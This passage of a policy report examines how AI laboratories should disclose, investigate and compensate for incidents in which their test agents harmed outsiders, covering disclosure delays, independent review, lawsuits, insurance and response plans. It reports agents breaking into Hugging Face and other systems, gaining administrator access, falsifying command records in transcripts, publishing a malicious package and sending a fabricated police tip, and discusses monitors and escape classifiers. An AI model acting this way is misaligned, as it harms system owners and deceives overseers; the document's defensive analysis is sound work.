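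That first statement was easier to make than most, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion. A fixed deadline would help most when nobody outside the company knows about an incident, because no outsider can then complain about a delay. The Business Times notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems package repository, only after third parties reported them.

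As The Next Web pointed out, OpenAI accepted fixed deadlines when it signed the EU code of practice. The code gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. These reports go only to regulators, but the deadline suggests that a company can write something useful about a complex case within a week. OpenAI could keep its slower schedule for the full report and set a separate deadline of a few days for a short first statement.

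The framework improves on OpenAI's earlier practice because staff now have to ask whether a case affected outsiders, even if it started as a research finding. OpenAI had said it stayed silent about the wiki partly because the behaviour resembled something it had already reported, but that resemblance does not help the website's owner. The framework is still voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on. The company acknowledges that the industry has no explicit standard for such disclosures. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

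### A median of 70 days

Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an AI agent took harmful actions that its operator had not intended. By 30 October, it listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents and the exact model and version in 12%.

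The true median is probably longer, because the ledger leaves out incidents that companies are still keeping secret. Recent incidents also lower the median, since Manifold could include only those that were disclosed quickly. One that began on 1 August could be in the ledger by 30 October only if somebody disclosed it within 90 days.

Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform for detecting and responding to threats involving AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps*, 2026), and poor disclosure by AI companies gives customers a reason to buy their own monitoring. Others can check the dates of disclosures fairly easily, but whether a company has "fully" disclosed a root cause depends much more on Manifold's judgement.

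The median also combines the time companies took to notice an incident with the time they then took to publish. A publication deadline would shorten only the second, but the total delay is what matters to an affected party. In about half of the incidents, a website that deletes its logs after 70 days would have lost its record of the agent's first action before the company disclosed anything.

### What outside reviewers could check

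After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, interviewed nine of the company's researchers in some depth, and examined more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on their improvised message board.

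The reviewers at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. To test how complete the set was, the reviewers then took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An outsider relying on published extracts couldn't have checked what OpenAI supplied in this way.

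Other checks were weaker. Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the reviewers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time. Agents had falsified the record of some commands in over 7% of the transcripts, although every case the reviewers found was a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but could not rule it out.

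OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the review's scope and terms. In return, the reviewers could state at the top whether OpenAI had made any important removals that weren't clear from the text, and they wrote that it had not. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but any reviewer who depends on a company's invitation will be under the same pressure.

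The review did not test OpenAI's own report, which the reviewers did not see before publication. In a letter to the company, the Office of Representative Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release, and criticised the limited dates. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised concerns about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. The criticism of the dates is fair, but OpenAI twice invited the reviewers back and gave them more data when they asked, which a company trying to hide the agents' behaviour would probably not have done.

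In July, METR said a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or test environments, and interviews with staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expected this work to take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower reviews could establish basic facts sooner. The August review was one of these. In October, METR and Redwood staff spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Those findings are a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the break-in sooner.

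METR also planned to review Anthropic's incidents. The same list had no report on them as of 23 November, but it also omits the August report on Hugging Face, so one may have been published without being listed. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from METR's probe of the hacking incidents. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates in that report, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a say over what its reviewers publish.

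Reviewers could help people outside the laboratory most by checking whether the company found everyone affected. They could use the raw network logs to pick a random sample of 300 outside systems that the agents had entered, changed or slowed, and check whether the company had tried to notify each owner. They would need the logs because the company's own list would leave out any systems it had missed. If the company had tried to notify the owners of all 300, reviewers could be about 95% confident that it had missed fewer than 1% of the affected systems in the logs.

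### When an affected party wants silence

An affected party often has good reasons to want a delay. If the flaw that let the agent in is still open, a public account may attract other intruders. The party may also want to tell its own customers first. In the Medicare case, government staff were asking whether OpenAI was about to publish. Affected people who haven't been identified need a prompt public account, because they can't start protecting themselves until they hear about the incident.

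Suppose an agent breaks into a clinic through an unknown flaw in its booking software, and 2,000 other clinics use the same software. The clinic asks for two weeks of silence while it rebuilds its server. The agent's transcript shows that it tried the same method elsewhere, but doesn't show where.

The organisation can avoid much of this conflict by telling the other clinics only which software has the flaw, which dates to check and what to do. It can leave out the first clinic's name and how the break-in worked. It can tell the software's maker immediately and publish when a fix is ready. If the maker needs more than a few days, the national response team can warn the other clinics privately, or a public warning can include advice to take online booking offline for now. Clinics that did so would lose some appointments, so this advice makes sense only if someone is likely to use the flaw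 soon.

The first clinic should have a fixed time, such as one working day, to read the text and remove details that would identify it. It should not be able to block publication, because it already knows about the break-in and can disconnect its server today, while the other clinics can't make that choice until they are told. The responsible organisation should not make its help conditional on the clinic's silence.

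Under its policy on flaws in other people's software, OpenAI keeps its reports private by default, but makes exceptions when someone is already exploiting a flaw or when disclosure is in the public interest. It may also publish details without the owner's consent in certain circumstances. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that putting customers' safety first may often mean contacting a product's users before making an incident public.

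### An order of notices

Anthropic followed a sensible order in July. It sent notices to the affected organisations and its supplier Irregular three days before it went public, BTW Media reports. It went ahead even though it still couldn't reach one organisation. Waiting could have delayed the announcement indefinitely.

A plan could use a similar timetable:

| When | Who hears | What they get |
|---|---|---|
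| Within 24 hours of good evidence | Known affected parties, and any registry or host that can stop the harm | The first direct notice, with the planned date of publication |
| The same day, if unidentified people may be at risk | The national response team | Indicators, and any flaw the agent used |
| Within three days of the first notices | The public | A short warning |
| After 30 days | The public | How many parties the agent reached, how staff searched for them, and what remains unknown |
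| On a date announced in advance | The public | The cause, the repairs and any independent review |

The organisation should warn the public at once if a malicious package is still available or passwords stolen from outsiders still work. It can wait a little longer than three days if it has found everyone affected and the warning would expose a flaw that someone is about to fix.

The warning itself can be very short. This one comes from an invented laboratory whose agent has published a package:

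> On 4 May, between 09:10 and 10:05 UTC, our AI agent published a harmful Python package called "csv-fieldkit" on PyPI. PyPI has removed it, but **uninstalling it from your computer is not enough**. If you installed it, disconnect the machine and use a different one to replace every password and key the package could read. If you run a private mirror, delete versions 1.0 to 1.2 from it. The code sent data to 203.0.113.71, so please search your network logs for that address. We know of nine affected machines and think there are more. We do not yet know why the agent did this. We will update this page by 18:00 UTC on 8 May. Our security team will answer questions by phone or email at any hour.

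The laboratory leaves out the cause because people can replace a password without knowing it, and early explanations are often wrong. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that Anthropic's September assessment of its incidents contradicted the explanation it had given in July. The names of affected parties can wait until those parties agree to publication, and in many cases nobody else will ever need them. A description detailed enough to exploit a flaw should wait until most users have installed the fix.

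Later reports should include the details that companies in Manifold's ledger mostly withheld, such as the exact model and version, its instructions and the tools it had. Another company running the same model needs these details to judge whether it has the same problem. Nelson suggests borrowing from CVE, the public catalogue that gives each software flaw its own entry, though he concedes that the match isn't perfect. A software flaw is usually the same in every copy of a product, but an agent may behave differently with another prompt or set of tools, so an entry for an agent incident would have to describe the prompt and the tools.

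Reports should also state how many runs the organisation searched. OpenAI fairly warned that its six September reports describe individual instances and don't show how often such behaviour occurs, but this leaves readers unable to judge the risk. In July, Anthropic gave both the number of relevant runs and the total searched, six out of 141,006, which gives readers a starting point.

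## Who pays for the cleanup?

The owner of an affected system pays for the repair unless it can recover the money from someone else. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) describes this as the usual result when a laboratory's test agents break into another company. The owner can seek the money from the responsible organisation or an insurer, but both routes have large gaps, and many losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit.

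### The bills

The owner's first large cost is usually the investigation, whether it hires a forensic firm or takes its own engineers off other work. It then has to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and a shop or clinic loses income while its system is down. If the agent copied personal data, the owner may also have to pay to notify customers, because data breach law puts that duty on whoever held the data. According to Legal 500, the owner can also face claims, for example from customers who think it should have protected them better.

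Some costs never appear on an invoice. Salaried staff cost the same whether they spend the week on repairs or on their normal work, so an owner can easily leave their time out of a claim. A volunteer, such as the German wiki's administrator, has no payroll record. A thief may misuse stolen data a year later, when it may be impossible to show that they got it through the agent rather than another leak.

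By default, the responsible organisation pays only its own costs. OpenAI, for example, pays to search its old records, but the affected people it finds still have to pay for their own repairs.

### What California has asked a court to do

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other people's systems without authorisation. The state also alleges that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects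 a community or a considerable number of people.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the state still has to prove that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, which doesn't quite match OpenAI's technical report. The report says the company's responders found Hugging Face credentials in a storage account and contacted Hugging Face themselves.

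OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, has responded to the suit through the press. He told NPR that it seemed to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK covered the case. About a week after the filing, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter.

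NPR reports that the state wants "monetary damages", but the complaint's title lists no damages. According to IBTimes UK, California wants:

- court orders to change OpenAI's conduct
- the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition
- disgorgement, which means giving up profits made through the misconduct
- a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation

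With two named defendants, each violation would carry $5,000 in penalties. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack.

Almost none of these remedies would reimburse the affected parties. Civil penalties go to public funds. An order to return money covers only what the defendant gained, and OpenAI never received what Hugging Face spent on rebuilding its servers. An order to abate the nuisance comes closer to reimbursement, because California courts can make a defendant pay to remove a continuing hazard, as they did with lead paint in old houses. But that money doesn't cover repairs the owner has already finished.

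The suit could still help affected parties indirectly by making evidence public. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If a state with subpoena powers got so little, a small business trying to prove its own case is unlikely to get more.

Two other suits also focus on future conduct. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit. Florida's attorney general wants a temporary injunction against developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party (National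 Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*). Neither plaintiff is known to be claiming the cost of repairing its own systems.

### Negligence and the duty to limit a danger

An affected party that sues for negligence has to show that the responsible organisation owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The claimant still has to prove negligence, and the defendant can still argue that the claimant was partly to blame, for instance because it had left a password in a public file.

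The type of loss is often a bigger obstacle, because American courts usually don't let a stranger recover purely financial losses by suing for negligence. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses claim lost income from a gas company whose leak had driven their customers away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The same rule could stop an owner from recovering $4,000 spent on checking and rebuilding a server that still works. A court might treat altered data as damaged property, but the law on this is unsettled.

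Under section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if the conduct was not wrongful. For example, a driver whose load falls onto a road through no fault of their own must take reasonable steps to clear it or warn other drivers.

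The reasoning suits agent incidents well. A laboratory may have run its test carefully, but once it knows that its agent has left a working password in public, only prompt action can limit the damage. Waiting a month could count as a separate failure. However, section 39 covers only physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to land and tangible things. It would probably apply if an agent disabled a hospital system and a patient was injured as a result. A court would have to extend it to cover the copying of a customer list, and courts are free to reject the Restatement altogether.

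The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover destroyed or corrupted data. But they compensate only individuals, not companies, and they exclude data used professionally. They also wouldn't compensate somebody harmed by a model that its developer had never put on the market.

### Computer misuse claims

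The CFAA, the US law against unauthorised computer access, also lets victims sue. Its definition of loss closely matches recovery costs. It includes the cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as income lost to an interruption. In most cases, the loss has to reach $5,000 within a year. The victim also has to prove that the access was intentional, and the Act rules out civil claims for negligently designed software.

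California's computer crime law has no such minimum. It lets the owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, and the court may make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. However, the defendant must have acted "knowingly and without permission". LASST argues that OpenAI knowingly caused its agents to access Hugging Face, and uses section 1714.46 to answer the objection that the agents acted on their own. But that section only removes a defence and doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

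OpenAI can reply that its staff believed the test was isolated. The state says OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, which would weaken this reply, although missing a sign is closer to carelessness than to knowledge. The state's claim would be much stronger if staff had seen an agent inside someone else's system and let it continue.

### Contract

Most affected parties have no contract with the responsible organisation. The main exceptions are online services. If an agent opens an account and accepts the service's terms, those terms may bind the organisation running the agent, because American law generally allows software to form a contract even when no person reviewed its actions. The service could then claim for a breach of its terms, but this would not help strangers who downloaded something from the account.

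Contracts matter more after the affected party has been paid, when the companies involved divide the cost. A laboratory might recover part of what it paid from the supplier of a faulty test environment, but the affected party shouldn't have to wait while the two companies argue.

### What the laboratories have offered

There is no public record of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta paying an affected party for its cleanup, though a confidential settlement is possible. The documented help is practical, such as OpenAI's engineers helping JFrog reproduce flaws in its software and Anthropic working with two of the organisations its models had entered.

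Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI. He asked it to release complete records of the agents' activity and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build security tools (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). As of 27 July, OpenAI had agreed to neither request (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*), and no later agreement is known. Better security tools might well prevent more harm than a cash payment to one company, and they would help the whole field. But the people whose accounts the agents used would still have to pay for their own repairs.

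### What insurance is likely to cover

An affected party with a cyber policy can usually claim for forensic help, data restoration and lost income, whoever the intruder was. The policy pays only for losses above a deductible, so a policyholder with a $4,000 loss and a $10,000 deductible gets nothing. After paying a large claim, the insurer can try to recover the money from the responsible organisation. Insurers have far more experience with such lawsuits than most of their customers.

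The responsible organisation's general liability policy will probably not pay for damage to a stranger's data, because standard American wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. The Insurance Services Office, whose forms many American insurers use, has also offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. An insurer and its customer could disagree about how these exclusions apply to an agent's actions.

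A cyber policy is more promising because many also cover claims by outsiders. However, the wording often requires a security failure or unauthorised use of the customer's own system. If an employee properly starts an agent, and the agent uses its ordinary internet connection to enter someone else's server, the insurer could argue that neither happened. It might also refuse to pay if the company had deliberately switched off safeguards. Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, so coverage depends on the individual policy. There doesn't seem to be a published decision on a claim from any of the 2026 incidents.

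### Fifteen losses that nobody would sue over

In this invented case, an agent publishes a malicious package, and 15 machines, each with a different owner, install it. All the figures are assumptions, including the value of working time at $100 an hour.

| Affected systems | Number | Hours each | Other costs each | Loss each | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable test machines | 9 | 6 | None | $600 | $5,400 |
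| Office computers that need rebuilding | 5 | 30 | $1,000 in lost business | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Server with customer data | 1 | 100 | $6,000 for an outside expert and customer notices | $16,000 | $16,000 |

The total loss is $41,400. Suppose a lawsuit costs the claimant $50,000, each side pays its own lawyers, and the chance of winning is 50%. The server's owner would spend $50,000 for an average return of $8,000. Suing alone would make financial sense only for an owner who had lost more than $100,000.

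If the 15 owners sued together, they would recover $20,700 on average, still less than half the cost. They would lose $4,300 on average even if a court always made the laboratory pay their legal fees when they won. An owner in California could try small claims court, where costs are low and a company can claim up to $6,250. That might suit someone with a $4,000 loss, but the other owners may live in different states or countries, and every owner would still face the legal obstacles described above.

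### Claims, a standing offer or a shared fund

If owners have to claim case by case, the laboratory in this example would probably pay nothing. Courts are still the right place for a large loss or a serious dispute about what the agent did, because they can order a company to produce records and can test its evidence.

With a standing offer, the organisation promises in advance to pay reasonable cleanup costs without admitting fault. The owner of an affected system would only need to show that the agent reached it and what the repair cost. If assessing each claim took five hours, the whole incident would cost the laboratory $48,900, slightly less than the assumed cost of one lawsuit. But since none of the owners would sue, the laboratory could save nearly all of that by refusing to pay. A company therefore needs a reason other than saving money to make the offer, such as its reputation or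 a legal requirement. This may be partly why no laboratory appears to have announced such an offer.

A standing offer should include a fixed hourly rate for staff and volunteers, so that a wiki administrator can claim without an invoice. An independent assessor should settle disagreements about what counts as reasonable. An owner who accepts $600 for a rebuilt machine shouldn't have to stay silent or give up a later claim if somebody misuses its data. To prevent false claims, the assessor can check every claim against the transcripts and the owner's logs, but an owner shouldn't lose out just because the organisation's records are incomplete.

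A standing offer fails when nobody knows whose agent caused the harm, or when the company responsible can't pay. A small distributor like the invented Harrowby Parts might go bankrupt after a bad incident. A shared fund, paid for by companies that develop or run agents, could cover these cases. The United States already has a fund like this for oil spills. Claimants normally ask the polluter first, and if it hasn't settled the claim after 90 days, they can turn to the fund. The fund pays them and then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

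If ten AI companies paid in $100,000 each, the 15-system incident would use up about 5% of the fund. One incident on the scale of Hugging Face's could empty it, so the fund would need a limit on each claim. It would also need to recover money from careless members, or careful ones would subsidise them. Setting up the fund would take years of negotiation, whereas a single company could publish a standing offer next week. It would probably be sensible to start with standing offers, add a fund for cases they can't cover, and leave large or disputed losses to the courts.

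### Does prompt payment invite lawsuits?

Telling people about an intrusion gives them evidence, which they can still use after the company pays them. The company's lawyers may object to disclosure for this reason, and to payment because it looks like a confession.

The law gives more protection to the payment itself. In California, a claimant can't prove liability with evidence that someone offered money or services as a compromise or for humanitarian reasons. The federal rule covers only offers to settle a disputed claim, so it may not cover an offer made before anyone has complained. Lawyers should therefore keep the payment letter separate from the factual notice and state that the payment is not an admission of fault.

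Experience in medicine also suggests that openness can reduce lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. The rate of lawsuits later fell by about two thirds. Malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but claims did not surge as feared. Staying silent also carries legal risk, because the owner may find out anyway, from its logs, a researcher or a state investigation, and can then claim for the extra damage done while the organisation said nothing.

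Many liability insurance policies do not reimburse payments that the policyholder made without the insurer's consent. An organisation that plans to compensate people quickly should agree the terms with its insurer in advance, including an amount that staff can pay without asking the insurer first.

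## What should the plan contain before anything happens?

Most of what recovery depends on has to be arranged before an incident. The organisation needs to agree a spending limit with its insurer, keep logs that staff can consult, and look up contact numbers, since staff will struggle to reach a package registry within minutes without one. The plan should settle who makes each decision, what the agent can change outside the organisation, how staff would undo each change, and whom they would call. The laboratories' published commitments are much stronger on stopping an agent than on helping the people it has harmed.

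### What the laboratories have committed to

Early plans dealt mainly with the developer's own model. *Deployment corrections* (2023) proposed an incident response framework for models that people use through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can still restrict access if a model proves dangerous. Restricting access limits future harm but doesn't repair anything the model has already changed on someone else's computer.

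OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff first decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then establish its cause, scope and impact, contain it, and work on longer-term fixes. OpenAI also checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities, or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". This is the only step in the outline that could include notifying an affected party, though the internal plan may contain more.

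In its August report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to that plan. The protocol would set severity levels that trigger a response, name the teams that must take part, and clarify who has the authority to pause activity, isolate systems and approve restoration. It would also cover who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". OpenAI described the work as ongoing.

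OpenAI has a more specific rule for the most severe alerts from its monitoring system, which page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page. On 27 June, on-call staff saw agents scanning the internal network and advised that the test could continue. Under the new rule, they would need a good reason not to pause, but people who expect hacking in a hacking test could still dismiss the alert as false.

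Thirty minutes is also a rather long time to let an agent keep running after an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, so an agent could run for an hour in total before anyone has to stop it. The package that Claude published was available for about an hour, and 15 machines ran it. It would be safer to cut off the agent's outgoing connections as soon as the alert arrives, then use the 30 minutes to decide whether to restore them.

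Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to check that environments are sealed before every evaluation and to monitor tests as they run.

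The post doesn't set out steps for notifying outsiders or repairing their systems. Anthropic notified people within days in July, so a company can act quickly without publishing a procedure, but affected parties then have no commitment to hold the company to.

### What public bodies recommend

The main public guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and the eighth is "Coordinate with Affected Parties".

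According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the eighth practice includes notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target. That would cover the owners of accounts that agents used as relays. The agencies also recommend giving the affected parties' responders timelines and transcripts, which none of the laboratory commitments above promises.

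Organisations should keep time-stamped logs that agents can't tamper with, have people verify the key facts, and cross-check findings with a model from a different family. Before restarting, they should test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts or resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

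TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the guidance for addressing laboratories but not the organisations their agents reach. The writer, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, and says about half of them reached an outside party. Mitiga could gain business from such worries, but the criticism is partly right. The eighth practice helps affected parties only if the laboratory follows it, and it doesn't advise a clinic or a wiki on how to prepare for someone else's agent.

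The article also objects to the agencies' definition of an incident, which leaves out actions caused by prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads). The distinction is useful for studying why agents misbehave, but it makes no difference to a shop that has lost its customer records.

NIST is considering adding a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions to SP 800-61, its incident response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

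Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. A defence official is now designing a process for laboratories to report incidents to the federal government, but affected parties would still need to hear from somebody directly.

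### What should trigger the plan, and who decides?

The rest of this plan is a proposal, although parts of it follow the practices above.

The plan should start when staff have good reason to think that an agent has had an unplanned effect on anyone outside the organisation, whatever the cause. OpenAI's examples of triggers are attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past other people's security controls. These would catch most break-ins, but they could miss other kinds of harm. For example, TechRadar mentions that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. A trigger based on outside effects would cover that case, along with the posts on the German wiki that OpenAI handled as a research matter.

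Each decision needs one owner, and a deputy who can act when the owner is asleep. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from an industry group, includes a responsibility matrix, a common tool that separates the person who does a job from the person who answers for it. For an incident that affects outsiders, the decisions could be divided like this:

| Decision | Owner | Limits |
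|---|---|---|
| Pause agents and cut their connections | On-call engineer | Needs nobody's approval |
| Ask a registry or host to remove something | On-call engineer | Must save a copy first if possible |
| Send the first notice | Outreach lead | Lawyers have two hours to comment but can't block it |
| Pay for urgent help | Outreach lead | Up to an amount agreed with the insurer |
| Publish a warning | Incident lead | Affected parties can remove details that identify them |
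| Restart the agents | A senior executive who doesn't run the test | Needs written evidence that the repairs work |

Lawyers will probably dislike the third row. But if they can hold back a notice indefinitely, they may wait until every fact is certain, while the recipient may need to replace a stolen password today.

### A register of external writes

An external write is any action that changes something outside the organisation's own systems, such as sending an email, placing an order or uploading a file. Before an agent starts work, staff should list every kind of external write it can make. For Harrowby Parts, the invented distributor, part of the register might look like this:

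| External write | Who controls the result | How to remove or offset it | Recovery route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a product listing on a marketplace | Harrowby | Restore the previous text | Full, unless someone has relied on the error |
| Order stock | The supplier | Cancel by phone | Full until the goods leave |
| Email a customer | The customer | Send a correction | Partial |
| Post on a trade forum | The forum's moderators | Ask them to delete it | Partial |
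| Publish a software package | The registry and everyone who installs it | Withdraw the release | None once someone has run it |

Someone should be responsible for each row and test its removal method. If Harrowby has never cancelled an order by phone, it doesn't know whether the supplier's staff can find the order in time.

The second part of the register records each write as it happens. The software around the agent should save the time, the destination, the account used, the run and the removal method before it sends anything. If it saved them afterwards, a crash could leave a post online with no record of it. When the outside service replies, the software adds the result, such as an order number. After an incident, staff can sort the entries by destination and start contacting people.

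The register will miss anything that bypasses this software, such as requests from a program the agent might start. Staff should compare the register with the network logs every week and investigate any connection that has no entry.

The register also has to list the agent's keys and accounts. In slides for a NIST workshop in May, Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, advised teams to catalogue the keys and accounts their AI systems use and to map where data goes. He also suggested a single decision tree for containment, covering what staff can isolate without breaking live services and the consequences of doing nothing. A team that knows which keys an agent holds can cancel them in minutes. Without that knowledge, it may switch the agent off but leave a key that still works.

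### Tags, logs and contacts

Tags let outsiders recognise an agent's traffic. An organisation can send all of an agent's requests from a few published internet addresses, label each request with its name and a contact address, and use a recognisable pattern for account names. A wiki administrator who sees hundreds of strange edits would then know whom to contact. Fixed addresses are more reliable than labels because anyone can copy a label. Neither helps when an agent sends its traffic through someone else's machine.

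The organisation should keep logs for longer than it is likely to take to discover an incident. The median delay in the ledger that IT Brew reported was 70 days, but Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company's earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, and one of OpenAI's published cases was about eleven months old.

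A year is therefore a sensible minimum. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle for a small company. An agent that completes 200 runs a day, each with a 2-megabyte transcript, produces about 146 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

Privacy is a better reason to hesitate about keeping transcripts, because they can contain customers' details or data that an agent took from someone else. National Law Review advises organisations to work out before an incident how to preserve evidence while following their retention schedules and privacy duties. Organisations could keep full transcripts in restricted storage for one year and a register without message contents for three years.

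Somebody also has to look at the logs. Lowenstein Sandler points out that logs no one queries are useful only for reconstructing the past. A weekly search for destinations the agent had no reason to contact would be a good start.

The contact list should cover every service the agent can write to, the national response team, the insurer and a response firm. The firm should have agreed in advance to reserve time, because such firms have been turning victims away. Staff should record each contact's phone number, hours and what proof it needs before it acts. Twice a year, they should contact each one, say that this is a test, and time the reply. If a registry takes six hours to answer, the plan can't assume it will remove a package within one hour.

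### Actions with no recovery route

In joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced in May, six agencies from five countries advised organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by the AI company TinyFish). An organisation could apply this advice by requiring a person's approval for any external action that has no recovery route in the register. It should forbid some of these actions altogether, such as publishing software under an unfamiliar name.

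Requiring staff approval for actions that have no recovery route makes the agent slower. Suppose it takes 200 external actions a day and 10 of them need approval. At three minutes each, they take up half an hour of staff time. The delay may matter more, because an action that comes up at 6 pm could wait until 9 am the next day. If 100 actions needed approval, somebody would spend five hours a day on them and would soon stop reading them properly. Staff should therefore keep the list of such actions short, and can approve narrow categories in advance, such as fixed-template delivery updates to existing customers.

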